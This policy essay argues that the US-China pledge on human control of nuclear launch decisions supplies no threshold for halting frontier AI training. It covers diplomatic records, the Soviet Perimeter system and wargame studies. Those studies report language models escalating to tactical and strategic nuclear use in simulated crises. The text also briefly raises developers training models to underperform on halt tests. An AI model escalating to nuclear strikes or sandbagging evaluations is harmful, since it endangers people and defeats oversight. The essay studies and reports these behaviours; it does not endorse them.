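# Why a ban on AI nuclear launch authority does not supply a trigger for halting frontier AI training

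## What the United States and China have agreed, and what a training halt trigger is

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment, called the "launch ban" here, is a political statement, not a treaty. It restricts the authority that the two governments may give to AI systems. A training halt trigger is an observable condition, agreed on by states in advance, at which they would stop training more capable models. It therefore concerns how capable AI systems should become, and the two countries have not agreed on one.

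Both governments reject AI launch authority, but that shared position cannot serve as the condition for halting training. The launch ban governs what officials permit an AI system to do, while a trigger has to be based on a fact about the systems themselves or how developers are building them. A government could observe the ban for decades and still train a more capable model every few months.

### Training, deployment and nuclear command

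Training is the computation that gives an AI model its abilities. A model like those behind current chatbots and software agents is a very large collection of numbers. The numbers start out more or less random, and the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly over weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting text and, in later stages, at completing tasks. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest training runs use more than 10^26 of them (a one followed by 26 zeros).

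Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to the public, sells it to an army, or lets its own engineers use it internally. The same model can be deployed in all three ways at once. Its capability, meaning what it can do if someone asks or allows it, is the same in each case, but what people have authorised it to do differs. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to new systems as developers finish training them.

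Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch, and operators judge whether the signal is real. Officers then brief the head of state, or whoever else holds the power to decide. Any launch order travels over protected channels to the crews who fire the weapons. AI could be used at any of these steps. Software that sorts radar returns or summarizes intelligence for the briefing is decision support, since a person still decides. Launch authority is the power to decide to use nuclear weapons and to have that decision carried out. The launch ban leaves this power with people. It is less clear how much of the process before the decision must also stay in human hands, and American law and military doctrine have their own wording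 on this.

### The record from Lima to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Reuters report *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) quoted a White House statement that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the statement, they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

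The nuclear sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence"; the contrast between humans and AI comes from the setting and from how officials and reporters presented the deal. The second sentence calls for care in developing military AI, which presupposes that both countries will keep developing it.

Renshaw and Hunnicutt attributed the agreement to the White House and described it as the first such declaration by the two countries. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, China had never made this statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. At the same meeting, the two presidents openly disagreed about American export controls on advanced technology, which Xi criticised. The controls cover the most advanced chips and the tools for making them,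 and they are relevant to training because frontier models need large numbers of these chips.

Nearly two years later, under President Donald Trump, AI became a regular topic of discussion between the two governments. Asia Times (2026) reported before Xi's state visit to Washington that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. The first official talks took place just before the visit. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said they were part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

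At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) interpreted Trump's post as a sign that he would maintain his long-standing opposition to guardrails.

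The visit ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" and hold its next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared this wording with the Chinese State Council's. The Chinese version is almost identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in November" rather than "by November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reported the same two results.

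"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and in these documents it means AI in general. AI researchers tend to use the word for a system that outperforms people at everything. Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced the two sides had agreed to adopt the new term. The State Council's account still refers to AI. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that two official accounts of one agreement can differ even when officials have plainly worked on the wording together.

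Berkowitz noted a larger gap, which was that nobody had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, and found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

The American phrase "next exchange" implies that the September talks counted as the Dialogue's first. On 11 November Russian state media reported a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for the United States, to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said that work on a new round of AI talks with China had begun on Trump's instructions. He said the talks were meant to protect both countries from emerging risks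 and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two governments were setting up direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. Sputnik gave no date, agenda or result for a session, and it remains unclear whether a formal one took place that month. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include limits on training, but the White House, the State Council and Bessent have described the talks in terms of risks, incidents and misunderstandings, and have not mentioned such limits.

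Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he restated the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three statements.

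The Chinese readout, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons (Yang and Wang, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). According to the readout, Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, while Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and superintelligence. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI in particular. Readouts are selective, so leaving out military AI and nuclear weapons is not a denial, but for now the only source for the military understanding is one American official.

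Trump described the AI outcome in looser terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relayed an NBC interview in which he said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions. A day later, he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, but did not specify which rules, as Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reported. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the military understanding would work.

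None of these meetings has produced a joint US–China text on AI. The Lima meeting resulted in a White House statement that China did not dispute, the September meeting in two parallel lists, and the Shenzhen meeting in a Chinese readout and an American television interview that barely overlap.

The one joint text from Shenzhen concerns nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met on 19 November, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Its other main points were reform of the United Nations, oil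 production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The Association does not list AI among the subjects covered. A declaration by the three largest nuclear powers would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima commitment and bring Russia into it, and the new dialogue could still do so.

### Whether the nuclear commitment is still the firmest common ground

The Shenzhen understanding appears to go further than Lima because it covers all major military actions, including nuclear strikes and large conventional missile attacks. If China confirmed Bessent's account in writing, Lima would become a special case of a broader rule.

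China has not done so, and the wording is weaker than it sounds. In one sentence, Bessent moved from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which are very different in scope, and he did not define "major". "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "control". An officer who approves every target a machine proposes, at a rate of one every few seconds, is certainly involved, but few people would say that officer is in control.

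Xi's formula is broader still. Taken literally, keeping "the development of AI" under human control would cover laboratory work, so it comes closer to training than anything else on the record. But Xi offered it as a Chinese position and did not explain what control would consist of, and Trump has not adopted it. The September results are the best documented, since both governments published them in nearly identical words, but they commit the two countries only to talk and to set up a line for calls.

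The remaining candidate is the Lima commitment, a written agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden made it two months before leaving office, and none of the 2026 statements quoted above repeats it. It is still the strongest point of substantive agreement between the two countries on AI, largely because the others contain so little. That makes it the sensible place to start when looking for an existing US–China rule to convert into a training halt trigger.

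### What a trigger has to contain

A training halt trigger needs a condition that both parties can measure, a duty to stop once the condition holds, and some way for each party to check on the other. An invented clause, with arbitrary numbers, might run like this:

> If a Party, or a company in its territory, trains a model that solves more than 60 per cent of the problems in Annex A, that Party shall within ten days halt every training run larger than 10^26 FLOP. While the halt lasts, inspectors from the other Party may examine the test records, and the electricity and chip-use logs of the data centres in Annex C.

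Suppose that Annex A is a set of break-ins to well-defended computer networks that testers have built for the purpose. The condition is then a model's score, and two teams who run the same model on the same problems should get roughly the same score, whatever they think of AI or of each other. The duty specifies what a company must do, by when, and for which training runs, so the company knows on the eleventh day whether it is in breach. The inspectors give each government a reason to believe that the other has halted, so that neither has to stop on trust while suspecting that its rival has not.

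Real negotiators would still have to decide who runs the tests, what happens if a developer trains its model to do badly on them, and when the halt ends. They would also have to defend the choice of 60 per cent, and of network break-ins over some other danger. These problems are hard, but the clause already has the right form, in which a finding about a model leads to an obligation about training.

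The Lima commitment lacks that form. It guards against a government's decision to hand launch authority to a machine, and the remedy is to take the authority back. The incident channel from September comes nearer, although it is the more modest agreement, because an incident involving an AI system is supposed to lead one government to warn the other. To make the channel a trigger, negotiators would have to replace the undefined "incident" with a measured condition, and the duty to warn with a duty to stop. Neither government has said anything about the channel that suggests the second change, and Bessent sees the competition to build better models as a separate matter. Reuters reported that, in the interview in which he praised the rule on human involvement, he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

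## Why a rule about authority sets no threshold for training

Bessent can call for both human involvement in military decisions and an American lead in AI without contradicting himself, because the first depends on what officers delegate to machines and the second on what the machines can do. Governments could regulate what is delegated, what the machines can do, how models behave, or what goes into training them, and a rule about one need not affect the others.

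### Four things a rule can restrict

A government could try to prevent AI break-ins to computer networks in four ways. It could criminalize using AI for a break-in, which restricts a use. It could require developers to build models that never enter a network without permission, no matter who asks, which restricts a behaviour. It could forbid models that have the skill to break in at all, which restricts a capability. Or it could cap the compute used in training, in the hope that smaller models will lack the skill, which restricts an input.

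Any of these rules can be satisfied while another is broken. A model that can break into a bank but always refuses to do so complies with the rule on behaviour and violates the one on capability. A developer with an efficient training method may produce a model with this skill and still stay under the compute cap. A ban on criminal use does not stop a company from training the model and selling it to security firms.

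Granting an AI system authority is a way of using it. Regardless of what the system can do, someone arranges for its output to take effect without anyone's consent.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that AI must not cross. The letter names no specific red lines, but its press release asks for a prohibition on particular "uses and behaviors". According to an AFP report in SpaceDaily, more than 200 prominent people signed the letter, including ten Nobel laureates, and the organisers would forbid uses such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons. The launch ban is thus the kind of red line the campaign seeks, though it is only between two countries.

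Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and other members of an expert council distinguished red lines on AI use from red lines on AI behaviour in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). A red line on use limits what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for video surveillance. A red line on behaviour forbids the system itself from taking an action, even to satisfy a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through a stranger's webcam even when that would help its user. Governments would typically enforce limits on use by punishing people who break them. For behaviour, they could also set design requirements that a developer must meet before the system goes into service.

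People sort the same examples differently. The World Economic Forum council lists impersonating a human as a behaviour, whereas eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists it as a use. Both make sense, since a fraudster can use a model to pose as someone else and a developer can build a model that refuses to. Users have to obey a rule about use, while developers have to obey one about behaviour. The eWeek article makes a more serious slip when it gives an AI system's "ability to develop chemical weapons" as an example of behaviour. That ability is a capability, which a model can have for years without anyone seeing it in the model's behaviour.

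The launch ban restricts how AI is used, and presidents, defence ministers and generals have to obey it. A matching rule on behaviour would require developers to build models that refuse to issue launch orders, but the record from Lima to Shenzhen contains no such request to developers. Halt proposals mostly concern capabilities, like the invented clause about network break-ins, or inputs, like a ceiling on compute. A few concern behaviour, such as a halt if a model under test copies itself to another computer without permission. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, starts from the dangers of unsafe "development, deployment, or use", so it covers work in the laboratory too. An inspector checking for any of these conditions would examine a model or a data centre, not a missile force's launch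 procedure.

### The argument and its four cases

The argument that the launch ban cannot supply a trigger has four premises.

1. The launch ban forbids a state to give launch authority to any AI system, however weak or strong the system is.
2. A system gains launch authority when people give it that power, through orders, procedures and connections to the weapons. Training does not confer it.
3. A capability trigger needs a level, T, at which training has to stop.
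4. A rule that treats every level of capability alike does not single out any level.

It follows that the launch ban does not supply T.

The opening premise rests on the Lima wording, which makes no exception for simple, reliable or clever systems. The claim about training is older than the ban. Futurism's *AI Could Start A Nuclear War*, an article on a RAND Corporation study, argued that AI will trigger a nuclear war only if people decide to build AI that can start one. Taking away a system's authority also does not reduce its capability. Days after the Lima meeting, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) warned that a model able to kill people keeps that capability when a company markets it as a taxi driver or a research assistant. The one exception is a system that seized control of weapons without permission, but that would be a loss of control,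 which is a separate reason for halting training and would need its own condition.

The same argument can be written in two lines of notation. Let A(x) mean that system x holds launch authority, and let c(x) be x's score on an agreed test.

- Launch ban: for every x, not A(x).
- Halt trigger: if c(x) ≥ T for some x in training, training stops.

A ban on AI launch authority can hold while a trigger for halting training fails, and the reverse is also possible, so neither implies the other. A company could train a model past the threshold T and carry on even though no machine has launch authority. A general could also break the ban by connecting an old desktop computer to the launch circuit, even if every developer had stopped training at T.

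| | Without launch authority | With launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A spam filter. It complies with the ban and falls below any trigger. | A timer script wired to the launch circuit. It violates the ban and falls below any trigger. |
| **High capability** | Today's frontier models. They comply with the ban and may exceed a trigger. | A frontier model whose orders the missile crews must obey. It violates the ban and may exceed a trigger. |

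A timer script of perhaps ten lines could send the launch order every midnight unless an officer had typed in a code that day. This would violate the Lima sentence even if the script does not count as AI, because the sentence does not mention AI and requires that humans control the decision. They would not control it on a night when the officer had fallen ill and entered no code. No limit on training could prevent such a script, because nobody has to train it.

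Frontier models are in the opposite corner of the table. They write software, conduct research and, as the experiments below show, can argue at length about nuclear strategy, but no government is known to have given one launch authority. A government could move a model into the cell on its right without further training, by granting it that authority and connecting it to launch systems. The timer script would need an enormous amount of training to move down a row, and none of that training would require a decision about nuclear weapons.

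The two governments could link the rules by agreeing that if either gives a machine launch authority, both will stop training frontier models. Such a clause would have the form of a trigger, but the halt would be a penalty for misconduct in nuclear command. It would take effect if either government gave launch authority to a timer script, but not if humans kept that authority, however dangerous the two governments' models became.

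### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system similar to the timer script, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leadership in Moscow. The leadership had grown more vulnerable as American submarine missiles became accurate enough to destroy command posts. A submarine close to the coast could cut the warning time from about half an hour to less than three minutes. Engineers began work in 1974, and Perimeter entered service in January 1985, or in 1984 according to an account broadcast by KPBS (2009). American intelligence observed a test on 13 November 1984. The Independent reported that the Soviets launched a communications rocket and a remotely fired SS-18 missile forty minutes apart.

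Valery Yarynich, one of the developers of the Soviet Perimeter system, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) how it worked. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors registered one, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and between fifteen minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut itself down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The crew there could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire.

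This amounts to comparing a few sensor readings with fixed limits, testing a telephone line and checking a clock. A computer performing a million operations per second, a good speed for the period, would need about three trillion years to complete the 10^26 operations in a large training run today.

People still made two decisions: whether to switch the system on and whether to launch. It is unclear how much of a safeguard the launch decision was. Thompson pointed out that the duty officer would be a soldier with a checklist, alone underground, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what Yarynich would do in that position, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

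Accounts disagree even on whether the system had a button. Blair (1993), an American nuclear analyst who had interviewed the system's Russian designers and operators, called it a doomsday machine. According to The Independent's summary of his findings, the sensors would activate the communications rockets automatically. He later described the retaliation as semi-automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, following Thompson, says a single man would make the decision, while other accounts place three officers in the bunker.

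Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another about whether Perimeter was fully automatic. The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed them in the early 1990s, and the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) made the study public. General Varfolomey Korobushin said that the system, once active, would launch all missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Central Committee, was sure that Dead Hand had been operational, though not fully automatic. Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, said that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's own advice. The evidence on Perimeter is much like the record of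 Soviet nuclear accidents, which Podvig (2025) calls fragmentary and traces mostly to semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews.

Who was right matters little for the independence argument. A fully automatic Perimeter built with 1970s electronics would have violated a rule like the Lima commitment, while one with a crew in the bunker might have complied using practically the same electronics. The two designs differ in whether an officer has to act before the rockets launch, which a capability test could not detect. Danilevich's reason for rejecting the automatic version also concerned authority. By his account, the Soviet military thought it too dangerous to leave the launch to a machine, and did not need to know how intelligent the machine was to reach that judgment.

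### Language models in the role of a nuclear leader

Perimeter could apply a rule but could not evaluate a crisis. Someone defending the threshold might therefore set T at the point where a model can make a launch decision by assessing an adversary, comparing options and choosing one. An older article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described AI that could guide decisions about escalation or launch as "off in the distance", but AI can now guide such decisions, at least in games.

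*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of eight fictional nations. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations for fourteen simulated days. Every day each nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Each model ran ten times in each of three scenarios, and all five escalated to some degree, often suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

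Two years later, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with stronger models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended, with a maximum of forty turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

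Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from about thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The game described these options in words, without numbering or ranking them. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

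In 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on the battlefield as opposed to the enemy's homeland. In 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic strike. The single game without nuclear use was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in forty turns. The models differed in how far they went:

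| Share of a model's games in which it reached each level | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took a side fourteen times, counting the game against itself twice, so the last column represents three cases. Both of GPT-5.2's were accidental and came after it had chosen a lower but already extreme option. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's play more than anything else did. It lost all four of its open-ended games against rivals and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but with a deadline it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. No model ever chose any of the eight concession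 options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The 95 per cent figure counts every game in which either side crosses the line on any one of up to forty turns, so a modest tendency per move would still produce a high rate per game. The rules also favoured escalation, because whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and territory decided most games.

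Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found more restraint in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger study with a simpler design. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions, with real states as the decision-makers. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in fewer than 2 per cent. Averaged over the models, the combined rate for threats and use was 31 per cent when North Korea was the acting state and 10 per cent when the United States was. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear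 one in others.

The counting method explains part of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it. Payne recorded at least 268 of roughly 650 moves, about four in ten, as nuclear, including mere signalling. His models stood to lose territory if they held back against an armed opponent that had been threatening them for several turns, while the models of Jensen and colleagues answered a single question. Language also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and notes that Payne ran all his games in English.

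Even if the true rate of escalation is uncertain, the models assessed a crisis and an adversary and issued an order, and general-purpose models could already do this in 2023 without special training. "Able to make launch decisions" therefore cannot be a future threshold. If the phrase means being able to send the order, the timer script qualifies. If it means being able to reason about a crisis and choose, models met that condition years ago, and a halt based on it would already be overdue.

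It could also mean being able to decide well, as a wise and well-informed leader would. The parties would then need a test of wisdom in nuclear crises, but Jensen and colleagues deliberately graded no answer as correct, partly because experts disagree sharply. Even if a model passed such a test and made better decisions than any president, the launch ban would still forbid it to make them.

These games are weak evidence about real delegation. They assume a model is in charge, so they cannot show whether a government would put one there, or what a general would do when a model recommended a strike. Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and lists the small number of games and the rapid replacement of the models among the limits of his study. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game about a border dispute between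 two nuclear powers, and concluded that it is still unknown whether the escalation comes from the models, the instructions or the rules of the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform military planning or policy until its designers can produce a documented case that relying on it is safe. A game is still enough to support the narrower claim that present models can fill the role.

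### Whether greater capability makes delegation more tempting

One objection to the independence argument is that capability affects authority, because governments give authority to systems they trust. Nobody would ask a 2019 language model to run a missile force, but a government might trust a model that reads satellite data faster than any staff officer and is right more often. On this view, each new generation of models brings delegation closer, and a government that takes the launch ban seriously should want to stop training before the temptation to delegate becomes too strong.

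Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments for handing military decisions to language models: the models can process more information and decide much faster than people, which could give an advantage over an adversary who still waits for a human. They also worry that leaders who formally keep the decision may come to approve whatever the model proposes (the next section covers AI that only advises). Payne cites 2025 survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems were in some ways more credible because people had less control over them. Futurism reported that Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 study, and other experts fear the American commitment to human control will erode as Russia and China build AI into their own command systems. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts no AI-started nuclear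 war any time soon.

Even if the worry is justified, it connects training to the risk that someone will violate the launch ban, not to an actual violation. A law against causing fatal crashes does not contain a blood-alcohol limit. To set one, legislators used research on how crash risk rises with drinking and decided how much risk to accept. A training halt based on the temptation to delegate launch authority would similarly require an estimate of how the probability of delegation varies with model capability, and a decision about what probability is too high.

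The launch ban specifies neither an acceptable probability nor the curve. No value of T would make the probability zero, even if the ban is read as requiring that, because a government can always wire up a timer. The wargames do not supply the curve either, because they measure what models choose, not what governments are willing to hand over. Public positions are some evidence, though weak, because governments can promise human control while they automate in secret. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. These states' declarations show no sign that better models have made delegation more respectable.

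The history of Perimeter also casts doubt on the shape of the curve. The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch with very simple machines, because its leaders feared that they would die before they could give an order. Yarynich presented the system as a source of restraint, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. If fear and lack of time drive delegation, a more capable model could make delegation more or less likely. It might make automation look safer, or it might give leaders better warning and so more time to decide for themselves. The credibility advantage that Schwartz and Horowitz describe comes from removing people from the decision, so it doesn't require a sophisticated machine.

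In practice, a halt on training would also leave every existing model available, including models far stronger than those in Payne's games. A government tempted to use such a system could do so the day after the halt. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems can already make nuclear war more likely by flooding decision-makers with information and speeding up escalation. If so, part of the danger comes from models below any threshold that the two countries could still set, and a halt on further training would not remove it.

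## What "human control" of a nuclear decision covers

A president can keep the sole power to launch and still depend on machines for everything he or she knows about an incoming attack. Slovic and Lin expect current AI to cause harm through this dependence, with human authority intact. Whether a promise of "human control" addresses that harm depends on how much of the process before the decision it covers. Governments have made both narrow and wide promises.

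### Narrower and wider commitments

The Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". American policy already covered more: in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same promise together that year. They repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, which commits them to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

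The word "informing" makes this promise wider. A satellite warning and the intelligence summary that an aide reads to the president both inform the decision. Under the Lima wording a government could automate both, but under the three-country wording a person has to stay involved in each one that counts as critical. The pledge does not define "critical", and "involvement" is as vague here as in Bessent's account of Shenzhen. The posture review also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the Lima sentence omits.

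In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law a month after the Lima meeting, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards mostly apply after the president has decided, so the act adds little on early warning.

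The Biden administration also barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from the actions that the posture review lists. That bar was in a framework issued under a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. According to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet on the replacement, the AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use must be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability up the chain of command. The fact sheet does not mention nuclear weapons, so the status of the old bar is unclear. The act of Congress still applies because a president cannot rescind a statute.

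Chinese texts are more general. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked the major powers to keep weapon systems under human control and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The same phrase later appeared in the White House account of the Lima meeting. The paper did not discuss early warning or nuclear command. In February 2026, Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the Chinese foreign ministry, presented the concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at an international summit in Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither the United States nor China joined the summit's declaration.

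China has also turned down broad wording on nuclear weapons specifically. At the previous summit in this series, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present promised human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear use. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sequence suggests that the narrow scope helped make agreement possible, though China may have had other reasons to refuse in Seoul, where the text dealt with much besides nuclear weapons.

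### The vote at the United Nations

The broadest text is UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025). It demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command and control systems, with or without AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble lists dangers that arise well before a launch order, including hallucinations (confident false outputs), biases in training data, and "shortened action and response windows". The resolution is not legally binding.

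The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

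The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own pledge on "informing and executing", so they were not rejecting human control itself. The United States probably had a further reason. Its *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution about military AI in general promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* found the same outlook behind both votes.

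China's reasons are harder to establish. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear powers but gives no detail. Those powers did not all give the same reasons. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, Russia told the committee handling the draft that such talks should take place first among nuclear-armed states, and that countries still lacked a shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" and "human control". India, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve command and control and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

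Russia's point about definitions served its own interests, but supporters of the resolution had trouble with the same words. Switzerland voted in favour but regretted that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. Australia, which also voted in favour, welcomed the draft as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That phrase is the Lima formula, and it is much narrower than what the resolution demands.

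### From sensor to launch

The table compares the Lima sentence with the US–UK–French pledge at each link in the chain from sensor to launch, assuming that every link counts as critical.

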